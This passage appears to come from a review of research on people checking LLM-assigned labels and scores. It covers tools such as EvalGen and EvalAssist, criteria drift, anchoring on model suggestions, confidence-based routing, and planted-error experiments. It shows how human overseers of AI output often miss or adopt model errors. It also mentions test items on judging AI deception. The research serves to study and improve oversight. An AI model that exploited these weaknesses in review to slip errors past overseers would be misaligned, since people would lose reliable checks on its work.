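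The gain from feedback followed almost the opposite pattern. Examples raised Attune's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.43 on essays, but only from 0.60 to 0.63 on patients and from 0.56 to 0.57 on products. Comparisons can put essays in order without showing how good the best or worst one is. The program is designed to score the winner of each comparison above the loser, which probably spread the essays across the whole scale, even though about 52% of the reference scores were 4s. A few essays with fixed scores would help to set the level.

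Giving every essay a 4 would have scored about 0.52, better than Attune with examples. With the true distribution of scores, Attune reached 0.61. Assigning scores at random in the same proportions would get about 0.36, so the comparisons contributed a good deal. But users seldom know the true distribution before anyone has scored the records.

Attune gained more from feedback than a prompt did on essays, but less on patients. On patients, the same examples added 10 points to the prompt's accuracy and 3 to Attune's. Attune's lead shrank from 24 points to 17 with examples, 14 with the distribution and 8 with the rubric. On essays, its lead grew from 6 points to 12 with examples, 15 with the distribution and 17 with the rubric.

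The rubric comparison also gave Attune some help, because the researchers translated each rubric by hand into criteria that Attune had found. The patient rubric reserved the top score for people unlikely to survive, while the researchers' version for Attune assigned it to unresponsive patients. Some of Attune's lead could come from replacing a judgement about survival with something a model can detect in the notes.

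Chopra and colleagues don't say whether the fixed examples count towards Attune's accuracy. Those records are correct by construction, and there were 4 among the 86 patients, 6 among the 500 essays and 3 among the 500 products. Six essays can add at most 1.2 points, so they can't explain a gain of 25 points. But the gain on patients is about two records. At 60% accuracy, one or two of the four fixed patients would, on average, have been scored wrongly beforehand. If the fixed patients count, they could account for most or all of the improvement, and the examples may have done little to improve accuracy on the other patients.

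The results also depend on the model. Attune used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and newer models might do better with either method. When the researchers ran the comparisons with four models, the models agreed on 66.2% of verdicts. Agreement on the final scores averaged 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. It rose to 0.57 on a version that penalises small differences less, so many of the disagreements were small.

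All four models judged the same pairs, so this test doesn't show how much the scores depend on which pairs Attune draws. Pokharel and colleagues simulated a similar problem with 30 records. They built two rankings, each from a different random fifth of the same comparisons, and the correlation between them was only about 0.55, where 1 means identical. Rankings of larger datasets were more stable.

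### Eight experts at work

Chopra and colleagues then watched eight people, including an emergency surgeon, a property lawyer and three teaching assistants, use Attune on tasks close to their own work. Each had 35 to 40 minutes. Participants started by spot-checking records across the range of scores, and annotated between 3 and 8 each. Five people added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. Despite the possibility of criteria drift, participants rarely returned to the criteria after a first look, perhaps because the sessions were short.

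Participants spent most of the remaining time changing scores, often combining methods. The lawyer selected a lease with heavy daily penalties, asked Attune to score all such agreements 1, and accepted the rule it proposed. One AI engineer dragged a film to 8, then asked Attune to score every similar film 8. On average, participants rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control over the scoring 4.0 out of 5.

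Attune's criteria helped people find problems that they could easily have missed by reading one record at a time. Participants could click on a criterion to see the scores of the records that matched it. One teaching assistant noticed that essays about the negative effects of computers had scored 7 and those about the positive effects 8, and suspected a bias. The surgeon saw a criterion for blood loss and added one for age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child.

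The study shows that experts can steer the scores, but not how many wrong scores they missed. It had no planted errors, no comparison group and no measure of whether the final scores were more accurate than the first. A person can feel in control while most of the errors remain. Without feedback, Attune got about 34 of the 86 patients in the accuracy test wrong, and eight annotations could mark at most eight of those. Editing a rule might fix many of the other errors, but only if the expert had noticed what those errors had in common.

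Some of the participants' trust rested on weak evidence. When they added a criterion and saw that no record met it, they took this as a sign that Attune's own list was complete. But the same result would appear if the model had failed to recognise the feature. Participants also liked seeing a plan before Attune changed any scores, and one said it made the changes feel predictable. However, users can know which records a plan will change without knowing whether those records should change. Some participants wanted a similar preview when they dragged a record, such as an offer to move similar records with it.

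Attune's criteria and rules come from the reasons a model gives for its verdicts, so they share the weakness of other rationales. Chopra and colleagues therefore treat them as useful patterns and ways to change scores, not as causal explanations. They add that neat scores and rules can give a false sense of objectivity.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) gives a good reason for this caution. The researchers asked five small open models to choose between two summaries, one labelled as written by an LLM and the other as written by older software. In most tests, the same LLM had written both, so the labels carried no information. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models' explanations changed substantially, even where their verdicts stayed the same.

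The verdicts were also unstable. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, the models changed their choice in 76% to 85% of cases. Making the models write down their evidence and then score only from that evidence cut this to 5% to 22%. Attune instead collects the verdict and the reasons together, so a clinician who reads "respiratory distress" in a rule still has to check the notes to know whether it justifies the patients' scores.

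## Correcting categories and criteria: what studies of tools show

Attune's users correct scores. Other tools let people correct a single label, the rule that produced it, the definition of a category, or the standard a model judges by. Corrections to rules and definitions change more records at once, so it is harder for users to tell whether each change was right.

### Labels and the rules behind them

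*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets a user relabel one text by hand or change a rule that labels many. To write a rule, the user groups phrases with similar meanings, such as "trust", "believe" and "agree with", and links the group to a label. In the paper's example, phrases of support are linked to "favor", but a negation followed by a phrase of support is linked to "against", so the tool labels "I do not agree with Smith being president" as against Smith. If the phrases in a text are linked to different labels, the tool can take a majority vote, and it assigns no label if the vote is tied.

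Suppose the bus analyst is sorting comments into praise and complaints. "Lovely" counts as praise and "shame" as a complaint, so the dialysis comment is a tie. She adds "missed" to the complaint phrases, and the comment becomes a complaint, two to one. But another resident's comment, "We've missed having a good bus," had been labelled praise because of the word "good". It is now a tie and loses its label.

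Changes to the rules take effect when the user clicks a button that reruns all the rules and labels the whole dataset. A scatter plot then shows every text as a dot coloured by label. Li and colleagues don't say whether the rerun keeps labels that the user corrected by hand. If it doesn't, the user has to catch the same errors again.

DALL also suggests which texts to review. It can pick the 10% about which a trained classifier is least sure, the 10% on which the rules disagree most, or all texts that no rule could label. An LLM then recommends a label for each text the user selects and gives its reasons. These suggestions direct the user's attention to doubtful labels, but not to errors that look certain. If the rules matched only "lovely" in the dialysis comment, the comment would count as clear praise and might never come up for review.

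Li and colleagues compared DALL with other methods in a study of 36 people. On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL's users reached about the same final accuracy as people who labelled by hand. On 10,000 tweets, they reached 85% accuracy much faster than users of the other tools, although that still leaves 1,500 wrong labels. In a follow-up with 18 people, those who had the LLM's suggestions were faster and more accurate than those without them. Participants who had the suggestions reported that they could often follow them and correct labels in batches, which saves time but can let through several wrong suggestions at once.

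### Concepts drawn from the text

Phrase-based rules work poorly for ideas that people express in many different ways. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents LLooM, a tool in which an LLM reads a set of texts and proposes concepts such as "Dismissal of women's concerns". Each concept has a defining question, which the model uses to score every text from 0 to 1.

Users of LLooM correct the definitions of concepts. Researchers who reanalysed their own data with it narrowed a concept of "policy-related" posts to posts that blamed a policy for a crisis, and added a concept for distrust of other people or society. One edit can change the scores of thousands of texts when the tool applies the new definition to the data. Users can trace a concept back to the narrower ideas behind it and read examples, but LLooM picks the examples that best illustrate the concept, while mistakes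 are more likely among borderline texts.

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) describes Policy Projector, a tool for people who decide how an LLM should behave. It lets users define concepts and write rules that use them. A user might define "violence" and "graphic details", then write a rule that if an output contains both, the model should rewrite it without the graphic details. A map places similar cases close together and shows which concepts and rules cover them.

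In tests, the system matched cases to concepts with 85.8% accuracy. If its errors on two concepts were independent, it would get both right in about 74% of cases, though a wrong match doesn't always change what a rule does. Rewriting a rule may not help when the fault lies in a concept it depends on. In the paper's example, the writer of a policy on medical questions may have meant only requests for medical advice, while the model applies the policy to any question about medicine. A reviewer who overrode those cases one at a time would be applying a narrower definition of "medical question" without changing the one the model uses.

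### EvalGen and the discovery of criteria drift

It is hard to write a good definition before seeing the cases it has to cover. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on LLM outputs.

An EvalGen user starts with a list of criteria, which GPT-4 can suggest. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes one or more candidate checks, as short programs or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those grades. It measures the match by coverage (*c*), the share of bad outputs that a check rejects, and the false failure rate (*f*), the share of good outputs that it rejects. The paper's alignment score is 2*c*(1 − *f*)/(*c* + 1 − *f*), so a check needs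 both high coverage and a low false failure rate to score well.

A grade therefore helps to choose among candidate checks, but it doesn't rewrite the criterion or produce a new check. In the study, participants built checks for a model that listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. All of them wanted a check against hashtags. One thought the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another was happy for it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same program, which only looked for the # character. It matched the second person's grades. More grades from the first person would not have helped, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading of the criterion.

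After grading, participants ran their checks on all 100 outputs and looked at a table of results. Only one of the nine went through the table row by row. The others looked mainly at outputs that had failed a check, which can reveal checks that are too strict but not bad outputs that passed.

In a separate test, two of the researchers graded every output from two other tasks, and EvalGen used 16 of the grades from each task to choose its checks. On 84 summaries of medical calls, the checks caught only 9 of the 27 bad outputs. On 100 product descriptions, they caught 36 of the 49 bad outputs but also rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones.

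Participants also changed their criteria as they worked. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Seven of the nine began with criteria, and the other two began by grading between 5 and 10 outputs. One of the seven later said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, but EvalGen made them finish the process and start again to do so. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of them also gave bad grades to outputs that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

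### When a correction is a change of mind

Suppose the bus analyst has told the model to score missed medical appointments as 4. After accepting 30 such scores, she reads the dialysis comment, decides that missed treatment deserves a 5, and changes the next ten. The tool's log shows ten overrides, even though all of the model's scores followed her instructions.

By a researcher's final standard, the model would have made 40 errors and she would have caught ten, a catch rate of 25%. By her original standard, the model made no errors and all ten overrides were overcorrections. She changed her mind, which neither count reflects, so the right correction is to change the criterion and rescore all 40 comments. In EvalGen, several participants realised they needed to revise earlier grades and were glad they could.

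The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model's output, so the change wasn't necessarily an improvement. Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing old standards. Their study had only nine participants, in sessions of up to 40 minutes, so it can't show whether criteria would keep changing in longer projects. If they do, a new model or a new batch of records could lead users to revise criteria that had seemed final.

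### EvalAssist: scoring one by one or in pairs

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found clearer evidence of people moving towards the model's view in a study of *EvalAssist*, an IBM tool for writing criteria for an LLM judge. The user enters a criterion, some outputs and, optionally, the result she expects for each. The tool then shows the judge's result, an explanation and whether that result matches the user's.

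In one of the paper's examples, the user expects a summary of a news story to pass, but the judge fails it for copying the first two paragraphs. She could reword the criterion, switch to a different judge or change her own expected answer. Only the first two affect the next run, but any of the three can produce agreement. Some participants changed their expected answers, especially after reading the judge's explanations. If a judge agrees with a user on seven of ten outputs and she changes two of her answers to match the judge's, agreement rises to nine of ten even though the judge has not improved.

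The judge may sometimes have been right. One participant called it "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric", but another complained that it "didn't enforce my criteria". Without reference labels, we cannot tell how often people corrected their own mistakes and how often they adopted the judge's mistakes.

The study compared two ways of using a judge. In direct scoring, the judge rates each output on a scale that the user defines. In pairwise comparison, it compares every pair of outputs and ranks the outputs by how often they win. Fifteen practitioners worked on summaries, inclusive emails and answers that had to be faithful to a company document, and did each task once with each method. Across the 90 sessions, they ran the judge 131 times.

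They ran it an average of 0.72 more times per session with direct scoring. This works out at about 1.8 runs with direct scoring and 1.1 with pairwise comparison, which suggests that people usually stopped after the first pairwise result. Ashktorab and colleagues think direct scoring engaged people more because it gave them more control. It also gave them more to adjust, since they had to define each point on the scale.

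Participants rated explanations as more helpful with direct scoring than with pairwise comparison, by 0.73 points on a five-point scale. Direct scoring showed explanations next to the results, whereas in pairwise comparison people had to click to see them, then read several to understand one ranking. Trust in the judge didn't differ significantly between the methods. People liked direct scoring for its clarity and control, and pairwise comparison for subjective qualities that were hard to put into a rubric.

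With direct scoring, the most common way to refine a criterion was to make it more specific (37% of changes). Some criteria became so specific that they worked for summaries of one article but not of others. This is a risk because users test a criterion on a small sample, then export it to run on a full dataset. EvalAssist runs each judgement again with the options in a different order and marks in red any that change, but it gives no warning when the judge makes the same error both times.

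### People decide what matters, and the model looks for it

If people tend to adopt a model's answer once they see it, one remedy is to have them form an opinion first. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a prototype built on this idea. Dietz argues that showing experts a model's judgement first anchors them to it, but that scoring long answers unaided is too demanding.

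The prototype is for evaluating systems that answer questions at length. An expert reads answers in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights or notes the information that matters. For a question about avocado farming, she might note that the crop's popularity has led to more crime. An LLM rewrites her note as a question to ask of each answer, and she can edit the wording. She also marks the item as essential, desirable or something to avoid. The model then checks every answer for the item, but it can't add items of its own.

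Before settling on a wording, the expert can click "Check Impact" to see which answers would match, with a quotation and a grade from 1 to 5 for each. If she finds the matches too broad or too narrow, she can reword the item and check again. The tool also shows whether the passage that gave her the idea would count as a match, which is a useful test because she already knows it should. Other matches that the model misses are harder to spot because they don't appear among the quotations.

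The expert still gets ideas from the systems' answers, which Dietz acknowledges could bias her. If all the answers leave out an important fact, she may not think of it either. A later screen lets her adjust the weights and check whether the ranking of systems fits her own impression, but she could also use it to make the results confirm that impression.

Dietz expects the preview to prevent criteria drift by exposing problems while the expert is still writing. It should help experts find badly worded items. But EvalGen's users also changed their criteria because they came across new kinds of output, which previewing one item won't necessarily reveal. Dietz reports no user study, so it isn't known whether experts using the prototype catch more of the model's mistakes.

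### Ambiguous category or model mistake

When a reviewer disagrees with a label, the model may have misapplied a clear criterion, or the criterion may be unclear. Overriding the label addresses the first problem, but the second requires a clearer definition of the criterion. Xu and colleagues propose estimating how much each problem contributes by comparing the model's misses with those of two people following the same instructions.

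Xu and colleagues tested the method on four sets of educational records, including tutoring conversations and sentences by language learners. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-3.5, accuracy rose on all four. The errors the method attributes to the model fell, while those it attributes to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Changing the prompt had a similar effect. They conclude that ambiguity in the task limits how much a better model or prompt can help.

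However, their formula splits the model's misses in proportion to the two error rates, which makes this result likely whatever caused the errors. If people miss 10% of the reference labels and the model improves from missing 30% to missing 20%, the share attributed to the task falls only from 7.5 to 6.7 percentage points. The two annotators' rankings of how unclear the tasks felt matched the errors they made, which gives some independent support for the distinction between types of error.

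The type of error can also suggest a remedy. When people rated how far a teacher's reply built on a student's remark, their errors were mostly one point off, and using 200 more labelled examples to improve the prompt raised the model's accuracy substantially. In the tutoring conversations, people more often confused categories that were further apart, and improving the prompt helped little. For such errors, Xu and colleagues recommend clearer definitions.

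An analysis tool could include a test like this before anyone starts overriding labels. Two of the bus analyst's colleagues might score 40 comments without seeing the model's scores. If they also confuse 4s with 5s, she should add borderline examples to the criterion. If they match the reference labels and the model doesn't, the problem is probably with the model. The test doesn't identify which labels are mistakes, and it needs fixed reference labels, which are difficult to provide if her standards are still changing.

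### What tool studies measure

Studies of these tools mostly measure how easy they are to use, how satisfied users are and how often the model agrees with users. EvalGen's participants rated how well the checks matched their grades on a seven-point scale, giving ratings from 1 to 6 with an average of 3.8. Low ratings mainly reflected participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. The EvalAssist study recorded runs, agreement, trust and mental effort. In Policy Projector's evaluation, 12 AI safety experts used the tool to write new policies.

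Some studies also measure the software's performance. LLooM's concepts covered 93% of texts on average, compared with 78% for an older method. But coverage measures only whether a text received a concept, not whether the concept was correct.

The user studies of EvalGen, EvalAssist and DALL did not plant errors or report how many wrong judgements people accepted. The DALL study was best placed to count these, because it had a reference label for every text and its participants could see the LLM's suggestions. However, it reported only the accuracy of the resulting labels, and a person could reach 85% accuracy either by catching many wrong suggestions or by receiving few of them.

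Researchers could plant errors in a tool study by changing some correct labels before the session. Criteria drift would make the results harder to interpret, because a participant who keeps a planted 4 may have decided that 4 is right. Planting only indefensible labels, such as filing the dialysis comment under "fares", would avoid this. But people catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones, so the catch rate would probably be too high. Researchers could instead have participants label some records before seeing the model's answers, then plant errors among those records. This would allow subtler errors, but participants might remember their labels, and they would have less time to use the tool.

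## Experiments that compare reviewers with people who judge alone

Studies of tools rarely show what a user would have decided without the model. Researchers can find out by giving the same records to two groups and showing the model's answers to only one. If they assign people to the groups at random, the groups should differ on average only in what they saw, so any consistent difference between their labels comes from the model's answers. Researchers also need reference labels to tell whether the answers made people's labels better or worse.

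### How suggestions change labels

In the experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara cited earlier as evidence of anchoring, 410 online workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and 200 from conversations in Boston about local problems. The New York set had 20 labels, such as "Employers" for speakers whose workplace had influenced a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as the crowd's choice if at least three applied it.

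Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or highlights already on the form. The table shows the average share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also applied to a New York excerpt.

| Workers who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
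| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three forms, so telling people that the tags came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimous choices. Some of the agreement between annotators arose because all five had seen the same suggestions, so it is weaker evidence of reliable labels than researchers usually take it to be.

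The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Without them, crowd workers found four excerpts in which a speaker mentioned basing a health decision on data, the least common of three personal motives. When workers saw GPT-4's list, the count rose to 19, which tied it with the second most common motive. A health department could draw different conclusions about its residents from the two sets of labels, even though people had reviewed both.

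Reviewing suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. But those who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which could account for some or all of the extra time. Workers with suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident, yet Schroeder and colleagues found no significant change in how often people failed the check questions, which tested only basic understanding.

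### How review inflates a model's score

Labels that people made with a model's help can make the model look more accurate than it is. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score. For a single label, F1 is twice the number of records that both the model and the crowd gave that label, divided by the number the model gave it plus the number the crowd gave it.

Suppose a model tags 20 comments as "access to health care". People working alone tag ten, including six of the model's 20. The model's F1 score is 2 × 6/(20 + 10), or 0.40. If people see the model's tags and accept ten more, they tag 20 comments, of which 16 match. The score rises to 2 × 16/(20 + 20), or 0.80, although the model's output is the same.

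In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 score across the 20 New York labels was 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who worked alone, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, an open model, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw Llama's suggestions. Scores tended to rise more on labels where the model had agreed less with people who worked alone. GPT-4's score rose most on a label for health education by community organisations, from 0.20 to 0.76, and stayed at 0.81 on a label for talk about life after the pandemic.

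Researchers had found this problem before LLMs. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied parsers, programs that mark the grammatical links between words. Students corrected the output of two parsers and analyses that other students had written from scratch, without knowing the source of either. One parser got 82.3% of links right when scored against the corrected student analyses, but 89.2% against corrected versions of its own output. It also scored about two points higher against corrected versions of the other parser's output than against the corrected student analyses, probably because the two parsers shared some mistakes.

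Those students had months of training and had each analysed about 800 sentences, so anchoring doesn't only affect inexperienced online workers. If an organisation asks its staff to correct a model's labels and then scores the model against the corrected labels, it will probably overestimate the model's accuracy.

### When a changed label is an error

The 15 extra mentions of data in the New York excerpts were not necessarily mistakes, because an excerpt can reasonably have several labels and some of the definitions were unclear. The published label guide uses the same sentence, about a church helping with childcare, as its example for both "Civic Organizations" and "Fear of Virus", perhaps by accident. A suggestion could have drawn a worker's attention to a label she had overlooked, or led her to accept a poor one.

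The unaided crowd's labels are also a weak standard for judging accuracy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowdworkers agreed with other human coders less than LLMs did. In the New York data, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (an F1 score of 0.62) than either matched the unaided crowd. This could mean the crowd was careless, or that the two models misread the labels in the same way.

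One way to find out whether the person's or the model's answer is better is to have someone else judge the disagreements without knowing the source of each answer. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) proposes this test for cases where people and LLMs assign different codes to educational data. Berzak and colleagues had already run a similar test on grammar labels. Where the two versions differed, judges preferred labels that started from a person's annotations over labels that started from a parser's output in 57% to 64% of cases, so anchoring had lowered quality.

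The judges' preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, when a student had approved an answer that only one of the two parsers gave. When both parsers gave the same answer, the judges were closer to evenly split. A reviewer could therefore look first at labels where two models disagree, but this would miss any mistakes the models share.

Following a model's judgement can also correct human oversights. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels speakers' attributes in several languages, re-examined cases where people and an LLM had disagreed. In several cases, the LLM had detected something the annotators had missed, such as a remark in Italian suggesting that the speaker was vegetarian.

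A model can still influence a person who reviews its labels. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a researcher audited a model's labels and decided from the passage alone whether each was valid. But the researcher had also read the model's rationale, which the paper acknowledges could have affected the verdicts.

### Accuracy where the model is wrong

Shi and colleagues compared people with and without AI help on tasks that had reference labels. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. The tasks included judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, answering factual questions, and identifying which of two replies a person had preferred. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

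One form of help gave people up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order, without showing which one the model favoured. In the other form, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest blank. People could edit the filled-in answers. The model then combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

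| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help, all items | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with help, all items | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy without help, items the model got wrong | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy with help, items the model got wrong | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy, items the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Help from the models barely changed people's overall accuracy, because losses on items the model got wrong roughly cancelled out gains on items it got right. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items, and people with its help got about 220 fewer of those right than people working alone. They got about 190 more right on the roughly 2,580 items Sonnet got right, for a net loss of about 30. With Gemini's help, people lost about 210 correct answers and gained about 290.

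The correct answers lost with help may matter more for oversight. When the robot's instructions were detailed and unsafe, people working alone judged 89.7% of them correctly. People with help judged 81.2% or 84.9% correctly, depending on the form of help. Accuracy on safe instructions rose with help.

Showing alternatives did little to help people recognise that the model's favoured answer was wrong. When that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception tasks and 16% of the time on the tasks about preferred replies. Both tasks offered two possible answers, so random guessing would have done much better. People couldn't see which candidate the model favoured, so they may have found the rationale for that candidate more convincing. Some may also have made the same mistake independently.

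Dividing up the task left people with less to decide than intended. In questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing the model's work.

In one item, a user worried that writing for streaming services had damaged the art. Three people working alone chose the reply marked as better in the reference label. One of Gemini's smaller questions was "Which option is better overall?", with the other reply already filled in as the answer. All three people who saw this chose the pre-filled reply.

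### Choosing between the person and the model

If people and models make different mistakes, software could try to use a person's answer only where it is likely to be better than the model's, which is known as routing. Perfect routing between Sonnet and people working alone would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tested automatic routing rules on 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Most of the rules relied on how confident the model or the people seemed. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, with gains in some combinations and losses in others.

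The confidence measures were too weak. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and Gemini's scored 0.68. Agreement among the people scored 0.64. One rule trained on earlier examples always chose Gemini over people working alone, so it missed all 418 corrections they could have made.

Routing low-confidence items to people also works less well if the model's help has already moved them towards its mistakes. In one deception item, a trading program bought shares after an insider tip and told its manager about it. The reference label was "not deceptive", and three people working alone agreed. Sonnet answered "deceptive", but with low enough confidence that a routing rule would have passed the item to people. The three people who had seen Sonnet's candidates all answered "deceptive" too, so routing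 would have corrected the error only if people had worked without help.

Sending people the cases where an AI is least confident has raised accuracy elsewhere. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and online workers check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI alone got 87.7% right. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it got 60.5% right, while a majority vote of people working alone got 71.3%. Using the people's answers for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

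The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which may exaggerate the gain, but a range of other cut-offs also produced gains. These gains were possible because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were hard for the AI.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that routing answers between people and an AI added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy of 68.9%. On deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

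### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate the causal effect of the help. They recruited people for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. This risk is greatest in conditions with few participants. Only 11 people judged the robot instructions without help, averaging about 175 judgements each, so a few unusually careful workers could have raised the unaided score considerably.

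On questions about facts and culture, the models could search the web when the researchers measured their accuracy for comparison, but not when they were helping people. This may partly explain why accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26.3 points when people saw Sonnet's candidate answers. But on a set of questions about bias and fairness, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

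Wrong reference labels could also exaggerate the losses. If the label is wrong and the model is right, the item counts as a model error, and a person who follows the model appears to have adopted a mistake. The researchers required at least 90% of the labels in each set to be accurate, so several hundred could still be wrong. In one apparent case of overreliance that they found, the model said that the AI whose behaviour people were judging had leaked data, and the model was correct.

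Such comparisons can easily go wrong, and the researchers caught two mistakes in theirs. Older ratings had ended up in the group without help, so it had about seven votes per factual question while the other groups had about three. More votes usually make a group's answer more accurate, so this made the help look worse than it was. On the cultural questions, the software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers from people using Gemini's smaller questions. That error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions.

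Other experiments make it more plausible that seeing the model's answers caused at least some of the losses. Jain and colleagues divided workers into ten separate groups and gave them different kinds of help on the sentences where the AI was least confident. When the AI was right, workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for those working alone. When the AI was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than those working alone, who scored 61.5%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

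Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern on 122 items where their AI had low confidence. Seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People working alone did badly on these items, so there was less room for wrong AI answers to lower their accuracy.

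### When the model is usually right

A study of medical teachers seems to point the other way. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* (Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues, 2026), a customised version of ChatGPT classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, using six levels from "remember" (recalling a fact) to "create". On 100 new questions, the tool matched an expert's classification 95% of the time.

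Four professors then used the tool. They classified some questions alone before seeing its answers, and others after seeing them. Their final answers followed the tool 75.2% of the time. Lopes and colleagues report that the tool raised the professors' accuracy, and that the professors were right only 29.4% of the time when they overrode it.

If those figures are reliable, the professors should have overridden the tool less often. But the paper gives no accuracy figures for before and after, and gives detailed results for only two professors. Working alone, one matched the expert on 18 of 40 questions and the other on 12 of 19. The 29.4% equals the first professor's record of 5 right out of 17. The paper describes those 17 as cases where the professor had disagreed with the expert and kept the same answer, so it is unclear how five could be right.

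The professors' questions also came from the 200 that the researchers had used to build the tool, and the tool's accuracy on those 200 had levelled off at about 90%. The study is therefore only weak evidence of how much the tool helped, although a gain is plausible when people who are right about half the time get advice that is usually right.

Such a gain would not contradict the results from Shi and colleagues. If a model's accuracy is *a*, and its help adds *g* points where it is right and removes *l* points where it is wrong, overall accuracy changes by *ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*. The table applies their measured gains and losses to models of different accuracy.

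| Model's accuracy | Overall change with candidate answers | Overall change with smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −3.2 points | −0.2 points |
| 65% | −0.9 points | +2.4 points |
| 80% | +2.6 points | +6.3 points |
| 95% | +6.1 points | +10.2 points |

In every row, people correct the same smaller share of the model's mistakes, so the overall result improves only because the model makes fewer of them. In practice, the gains and losses would also change with the model, since people may check a better one less closely.

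Averages can also hide where a model fails. Of the 100 questions in the exam tool's test, 81 were at the "apply" level, so a tool that always answered "apply" would have scored 81%. The exam tool mislabelled all four "analyse" questions as "understand". The professors needed the most help with this distinction, because the tool was meant to encourage questions that test reasoning rather than memory.

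Lopes and colleagues don't report how often the professors accepted a wrong classification, so we can't tell from their study whether the tool made its own mistakes harder to catch. Measuring that requires enough known errors for people to find, so Beck and colleagues planted them.

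## Experiments with planted errors: which mistakes reviewers catch

A reviewer who checks 100 labels from a model that is 95% accurate will see about five errors. If she catches three, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Researchers who plant errors can include as many as they need and choose the type. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues scored each of 2,784 participants on seven figures, four of them wrong, which gave more than 11,000 chances in total to catch a mistake.

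Planting errors makes an experiment somewhat less realistic. Participants who find that half the figures are wrong will start to expect mistakes, while someone reviewing a good model's output may go a long time without seeing one. But the errors themselves can be more realistic, as in the study by Beck and colleagues, who modelled theirs on errors that LLMs had made when reading similar tables.

### Slips and misunderstandings

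Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was right. (Scopes are categories of emissions, such as those a company causes directly or those from the electricity it buys.)

| Planted error | What a reviewer has to do to catch it | Caught |
|---|---|---|
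| A slip, such as two confused digits | Compare the number with the one in the table | 82% |
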